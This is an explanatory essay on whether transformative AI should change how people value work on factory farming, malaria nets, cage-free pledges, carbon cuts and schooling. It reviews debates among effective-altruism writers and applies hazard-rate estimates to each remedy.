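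In a 2025 post, researchers at Rethink Priorities argued against writing off whole fields, such as global health or animal welfare, because of AI. They wanted people to judge each project separately, and they answered three arguments against doing so. The post led commenters to distinguish projects that AI undercuts from those it merely outweighs.

### Three arguments for abandoning other work

People most often argue that well-behaved AI will soon solve problems such as malaria and factory farming, so human effort on them looks wasted. The researchers reply that saving lives for five years would still be worthwhile. They also ask how AI would solve these problems, since after something is invented, people still have to make it reliable, build the factories, find the energy and change the law. An AI that followed the preferences of most people alive today, who eat meat, might make factory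 farming cheaper and much larger.

The researchers add that if AI will solve everything, it will also solve AI safety, so the argument would make research on safety pointless too. This is less convincing, because some safety research has to succeed before there is a well-behaved AI to do the rest.

Pessimists argue that AI will kill everyone unless people prevent it, so no other work matters. The researchers reply that a nuclear war would also make most of today's work pointless, yet hardly anyone wants to drop all other work to prevent one. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI. If Ord's figure for AI is right, other work keeps about 90 per cent of its value. For someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, it keeps very little beyond what it achieves before the disaster, so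 the strength of the reply depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Some disasters would leave people or animals alive in terrible conditions. If these were likely, work against dictatorship or factory farming would matter more.

A more cautious view is that AI will change so much that people should save their money and wait until its effects are clearer. But there is always a case for waiting until more is known. Some knowledge will probably stay valid, such as whether chickens are sentient and what makes them suffer. A field that stops work also loses its experts, so nobody would be left to act when the time came. The researchers also suggest that AI's unknown effects on a project may cancel out. This holds only for what Greaves calls simple cluelessness, when there is no particular reason to expect AI to either help or harm the project.

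In all three arguments, AI is a bottleneck, a single event that determines the value of everything after it. The researchers expect something more like a long series of changes that reach different places at different times. They also think other work can influence those changes. For example, a country that learns to track diseases and cooperate with its neighbours during a pandemic may cope better with a crisis caused by AI.

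### Four kinds of obstacle

To estimate whether AI could solve a problem without human help, the researchers classify the obstacles as epistemic, cultural, political or economic. They then ask how many of these stand in the way, whether AI is good at overcoming each one, and whether opponents of a solution will also use AI. For example, nobody profits from keeping malaria parasites alive, but meat companies profit from factory farms and can use AI to lobby, advertise and cut costs.

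Inventing a medical treatment isn't enough, because someone also has to fund and deliver it. Excellent HIV treatments already exist, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the funding and organisation needed to deliver them. The researchers cite an estimate that this will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of overcoming each of the four obstacles. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of overcoming all four is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. If an AI clever enough to invent the solution could also persuade the public and outmanoeuvre the lobbyists, it would tend to overcome either all of the obstacles or none, and the chance would be closer to 80 per cent. Much of the dispute over farmed animals is about which of these assumptions is more realistic.

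### A pledge in an automated restaurant

In *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* (2025), Seth Ariel Green, who works on ending factory farming, predicts that AI will follow the same course as nuclear power. After seventy years, about 440 reactors produce roughly 9 per cent of the world's electricity, and none of the 70 or so now under construction is in the United States. Green thinks the world could have afforded far more, but a few accidents frightened people. He expects AI to kill dozens or hundreds of people in an accident or attack, after which Western governments will restrict it severely. He is predicting the deliberate halt described in the earlier example, but he doesn't explain how governments would restrict models that anyone can download.

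Green also argues that advocates would still have work to do if he is wrong. If AI made laboratory-grown meat as cheap as chicken, somebody would have to get regulators to approve it, restaurants to sell it, and customers who distrust processed food to try it. Even if the world were certain to end or become a paradise by 2035, he would want to stop factory farming sooner, because he thinks it is so terrible that ending it even a day earlier is worthwhile.

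Ben West, who mostly works on AI, replied that Green underestimates how much a real transformation would change. His example is a cage-free pledge, a company's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. West had already discussed such pledges with Lewis Bollard, who writes a newsletter on farm animal welfare, and Bollard had sketched six versions of 2050. A pledge by McDonald's would be irrelevant in three of them, where digital minds had replaced people, food had changed completely, or nobody wanted McDonald's any more. It would still matter in the other three, where McDonald's survived a radical change, AI turned out to be more like the internet, or nobody built artificial general intelligence. Bollard did not think the first three were obviously more likely.

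West doubts that the pledge would survive even if McDonald's did. Companies already treat a rise of about 40 per cent in egg prices as a good enough excuse to abandon their pledges, and robots taking over management would be a better one. A world that could run restaurants without people would probably also find something more profitable than a battery cage, and that replacement might be even crueller. West claims only that nobody should assume the promise will keep its present value, not that McDonald's will break it.

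Green answered that automation might affect these campaigns in many ways or not at all, and that persuading people to care about animals would help in every scenario he could think of. That is a reasonable defence of persuasion, but not of the pledge. An advocate who accepted both points would put more effort into changing attitudes and less into corporate promises that take effect in the 2040s.

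### Discounting what comes after

Vaintrob and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, turn this scepticism into a rule. They argue that advocates should count a project's effects only up to the point at which AI transforms the world, unless they have a specific reason to think the effects will last. They spent about three days on the review and consider its conclusions tentative, but they feel fairly strongly about this one. For example, the charity Anima International estimated how long companies' commitments in Poland will stay relevant, and Vaintrob and West's rough adjustment for AI cuts the median from 37 years to 9.

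Vaintrob and West look for exceptions in decisions that would be hard to reverse. The US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products, which keeps animal farming profitable even when customers don't want the meat. If a law like that survived a transformation, farms might keep raising animals that nobody ate. Blocking such a law could matter for a very long time, although Vaintrob and West know of no specific opportunity to block one.

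They have mixed feelings about the popular idea of training AI to care about animals. Developers may train future systems by entirely different methods, which would erase the lesson. A lesson that lasted could also do harm. If factory farming was going to disappear anyway, an AI with fixed beliefs about how farmers should treat hens might keep the farms going to treat the hens properly. West cites a proposed declaration that would give every being the right not to have its genetic structure modified. If it were enforced for ever, it could prevent people from breeding farm animals that feel less pain.

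Several commenters objected to discounting so heavily. One thought it more likely than not that artificial general intelligence would take more than ten years to have an impact or would turn out not to be so radical. Another expected rapid change and assigned probabilities to Bollard's six futures, giving a 65 per cent chance that physical humans would be gone, a 15 per cent chance that food would be unrecognisable, and a 15 per cent chance that nobody would build such an AI. That left almost no probability that McDonald's would survive the change. This commenter argued that a pledge still matters in 2050 only if AI hasn't transformed society, so a campaigner who assumes an ordinary future has also assumed nearly everything the campaign needs to succeed.

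### Dickens's two futures

Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, considers only two futures plausible. In one, AI progress slows because it reaches a natural limit or because people deliberately stop it. In the other, superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. He doesn't find it plausible that transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists. He argues that machines that can copy themselves could easily grow meat more cheaply than a farm can, and he thinks they could do far more than that.

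Dickens mainly criticises advocates who expect AI to solve the technical problems of growing meat but assume that the farm lobby and the regulators will stay as they are. One such article found no obvious mechanism by which artificial general intelligence would reverse those political pressures, and said it kept today's institutions so that it could offer practical analysis. Dickens replies that assuming governments will not change is also a prediction. He cites Kulveit, who objects to similar scenarios in economics, where AI transforms only part of society. Dickens thinks AI would overcome the four obstacles together, because an AI that can do research can also campaign, lobby and write policy.

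In a comment the next day, Dickens accepted that planning for futures without such an AI has value, and that the AI's unpredictability may be a good reason to prefer work that helps animals soon. Advocates can therefore assume an ordinary future or try to influence a transformed one, but they should not mix the two.

One commenter compared Dickens to someone in 1965 trying to imagine a future in which people had immensely powerful pocket computers but no human had travelled beyond the moon. Technologies advance unevenly, and it is hard to predict which will fall short. This is a fair criticism of Dickens's confidence. If the transformed future is as unpredictable as he believes, he can show that factory farming might end, but it is harder to see how he can rule out its survival.

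*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* presents the opposite case. It gives an 80 per cent chance that transformative AI would make laboratory-grown meat possible, and a 40 per cent chance that this meat or something like it would then replace most animal farming. Together, these give a 32 per cent chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog agrees on the first figure but puts the second at 70 per cent, which raises the overall chance to 56 per cent.

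The lower estimate depends on what people would choose once both kinds of meat were almost free. AI would make ordinary farming cheaper too, and a millionaire who could buy a year's supply of either for about ten dollars would pick the one they preferred. Only 13 per cent of consumers now say they would prefer laboratory-grown meat. Great wealth might improve farms without ending them, since giving hens more space would cost people almost nothing compared with their incomes. But people already decline many very cheap improvements, so they might not pay for this one either.

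### What the advocates still disagree about

All these estimates assume that humans as we know them continue to exist. A commenter who knows the AI safety field replied that most people in it expect biological humans to lose their central place even if things go well, and to live on as a small group, much as the Amish do today. Someone who wanted to mine Venus, for example, would send robots, which don't eat meat. Suppose there is an even chance that humans remain the main inhabitants of a transformed world, and that factory farms persist only if they do. The 32 per cent estimate implies a 68 per cent chance that farms persist if humans do remain the main inhabitants, and so a 34 per cent chance overall. Some of the disagreement between people who are nearly certain that AI will end factory farming and people who doubt it is therefore about whether humans will remain the main inhabitants.

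They also disagree about whether anyone can influence a transformed future. James Özden, another of Dickens's commenters, suspects that advocates can do little about a future that strange, so most of their influence lies in futures that stay fairly normal. Dickens thinks raising the chance that AI cares about animals from 90 to 91 per cent could still be worth the cost, and he tentatively suspects that animal advocates could do the most good by campaigning for a pause in AI. Vaintrob and West doubt most current proposals, as Özden does, but want more research into them.

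Whether a problem survives a transformation depends on values as well as technology. In March 2026, participants in the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* voted on whether artificial general intelligence that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, put the chance at about 30 per cent, partly because the AI would probably have values similar to those of today's humans.

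The remaining disagreements hardly affect what advocates should do this year. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (2025) accepts aiming for immediate results as one way to respond. Bollard (2025), in *Not inevitable, not impossible*, rejects the beliefs that factory farming is bound to disappear and that nobody can end it, since either would excuse people from acting. Dickens, Green and West could all support a campaign that moves hens out of cages by 2028, but they would disagree about one that moves them in 2045.

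### Three questions to ask about a remedy

The dispute suggests three questions that apply well beyond farming. Does the benefit arrive before a transformation? If not, would the problem persist afterwards, in a form that the remedy still helps with? And does the remedy affect how the transformation goes? Together they give

value = benefit before a transformation + (chance that problem and remedy both persist × benefit afterwards) + effect on the transformation itself

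An analyst who assumes an ordinary future counts all of a project's benefits as if no transformation could interrupt them. This is harmless if most of the benefits come early or would continue after a transformation. It is misleading if it changes the estimate enough to change how projects rank, and indefensible if the benefits depend on what AI is most likely to alter.

The table shows the answer to the first question for four remedies, starting from 2026. The 4 per cent hazard rate comes from the earlier examples, and the 10 per cent rate comes from a simple model that Vaintrob and West suggest. Each benefit is assumed to be the same size every year, except the pledge's, which phases in over the first ten years.

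| Remedy | When the benefit arrives | Share expected before a transformation, 4% hazard rate | Share at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | Around 2029 | 88% | 73% |
| Cage-free pledge | Phased in to 2036, then constant to 2063 | 46% | 17% |
| Carbon cuts, counting only avoided warming | 2037 to 2100 | 23% | 5% |
| A five-year-old's schooling, counting only higher earnings | 2040 to 2086 | 26% | 5% |

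### Malaria nets

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a $276 million grant to buy 92 million insecticide-treated nets and help distribute them across the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell expects the nets to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 of grant money each. In 2023, it estimated that an average net there gives the equivalent of 1.2 years of full protection. The benefit therefore comes within a few years of the spending, and a child who survives keeps that benefit when AI transforms the world.

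AI might well produce a better vaccine or eradicate the mosquitoes, but many families still don't have nets, which are an old and cheap invention. GiveWell thinks that half of the 92 million nets would otherwise go undistributed. Coefficient Giving (2026), formerly called Open Philanthropy, provided most of the money and says that 10 of the country's 26 provinces would otherwise have had no funding for these campaigns. A new vaccine could face the same shortage of money and transport, so malaria might persist for some years after the vaccine is invented.

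Nets probably have little effect on how a transformation goes, but the other two answers are enough to make it harmless to assume no transformation here. In 2023 GiveWell rated a similar campaign about 15 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. Even if nothing after a transformation counted, a hazard rate of 10 per cent would reduce that only to about 11 times. Uncertainty about how well nets work matters as much. GiveWell has since compared children born at different times relative to net campaigns, and found that the campaigns cut the risk of death by about a quarter.

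The prospect of transformative AI does affect the choice of when to give. At a hazard rate of 4 per cent a year, a donor who saves money for nets in 2040 runs a 44 per cent risk that AI will have transformed the world first. If the money would then be useless, it has to grow by about 4.2 per cent a year in real terms just to make up for that risk. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives a similar reason for spending faster. If people navigate transformative AI safely, it could make the world so rich that there is less need for such giving. This reason was secondary to the funder's expectation that other donors will soon have much more money.

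To spend more, Coefficient Giving now accepts health projects that cost up to $100 per year of healthy life, twice its previous limit. It has also begun to study AI's effects on the whole field. In *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, Mousa (2026) invites proposals for such work and observes that global health donors have historically assumed the future would be relatively similar to the past.

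### A cage-free pledge

A pledge helps hens only when the company carries it out. *The Tsunami is Coming*, an essay about AI and animal advocacy, notes that such pledges often need close to a decade to take full effect. If Vaintrob and West's median of 9 years is counted from the day of the pledge, the typical pledge loses its relevance just as it takes full effect.

In the table, a 37-year pledge is worth 32.5 years of full compliance in a world without transformative AI, about 15 at a hazard rate of 4 per cent, and fewer than 6 at 10 per cent. Assuming an ordinary future can therefore mislead a charity that compares such a pledge with something quicker. At 10 per cent, the pledge would have to look more than four times as good on that assumption as a project that delivers its benefits in 2029 before it was actually better.

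Even if factory farming persisted in a transformed world, the cage-free pledge would help hens only if the company, its suppliers and the means of enforcement survived too. One commenter on the Vaintrob and West review suggested that consumers might also have become rich enough to pay for cage-free eggs without a pledge. In that case, the campaign would deserve no credit for how hens lived by then.

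The most important effect of a pledge after a transformation might be the habits it leaves behind. If campaigns make people less willing to tolerate cages, and AI learns its values from people, millions of later animals could benefit. Nobody has measured this effect, so it can't justify assuming that the pledge itself will last. If a campaign only asks a supplier to open cages it has already agreed to open, the benefit is immediate and that assumption does no harm.

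### Cuts in carbon emissions

Some benefits of cutting emissions arrive much sooner than others. When a coal plant closes, the air becomes cleaner at once. Green cites an estimate that air pollution from fossil fuels kills about 5 million people a year. A government could justify closing many coal plants by the lives saved over the next ten years, and for that purpose the no-transformation assumption is harmless.

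The other benefit is less warming. A tonne of carbon dioxide takes about a decade to produce most of its warming, and much of that warming lasts for centuries. On the simple assumptions in the table, 5 to 23 per cent of the benefit up to 2100 would come before a transformation. These figures are a lower limit on the value of cutting emissions, because the carbon dioxide stays in the air whatever happens to society.

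A transformation could still change how much that carbon dioxide matters. Suppose machines could remove a tonne of it for $20 in 2050. Avoiding a tonne today would then be worth the damage it would have done until 2050, plus at most $20, because people could prevent any later damage by removing the tonne at that price. But removal on this scale needs energy, land and somebody willing to pay. Explosive growth could also increase emissions, as Halstead warns.

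Setting transformative AI aside is therefore misleading when estimating the damage that emissions cuts would prevent late this century, and it isn't clear whether doing so makes the cuts look too valuable or not valuable enough. The best response is to assess this benefit separately from cleaner air. If cleaner air alone justifies a policy's cost, the government can go ahead without a forecast of AI, but it needs one if the case for the policy depends on damage avoided in 2090.

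Climate policy can also affect the transformation. The Rethink Priorities researchers speculate that countries with better climate prospects might cooperate more easily over AI. But building a lot of cheap clean power also makes large data centres easier to run, which could bring the transformation forward. These effects are too uncertain to decide whether a coal plant should close, but they may matter for a large programme of power stations.

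### A child's schooling

A child who starts school at five in 2026 gets some of the benefits immediately, such as friends and something to do, and the parents get time to work. At a hazard rate of 4 per cent a year, the child can expect about ten of thirteen school years before a transformation. Being able to read also keeps much of its value afterwards, since people will probably still want to understand what is happening to them, and may have to vote on it. An analyst who recommends primary school for these reasons can safely ignore transformative AI.

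Economists, however, often value education by how much it raises lifetime earnings. Suppose parents pay 100 for extra tuition that prepares their child for a particular profession and raises the child's earnings by 10 a year from 2040 to 2086. Ignoring interest, the return is 470 if no transformation happens. If a transformation would end the extra earnings, the expected return is about 120 at an annual hazard rate of 4 per cent, and about 23 at 10 per cent, where the parents on average lose most of their money.

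A transformation might remove the problem that nets address, but a child saved by a net would still be alive. The benefit of professional training is what employers will pay for a human skill, and AI could reduce that directly, even in an ordinary future, as the earlier example of translators shows. Choosing a child's profession from past wages without considering AI is therefore indefensible, even for someone who expects the change to be slow.

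The third question may matter more for schools than for any single pupil, because a generation of well-educated voters might change how a country handles AI, while one such voter hardly will. If voters who can judge evidence are more likely to keep AI under control, general education has a benefit that doesn't depend on wages. The effect is hard to estimate, but it is another reason to prefer broad schooling to early specialisation.
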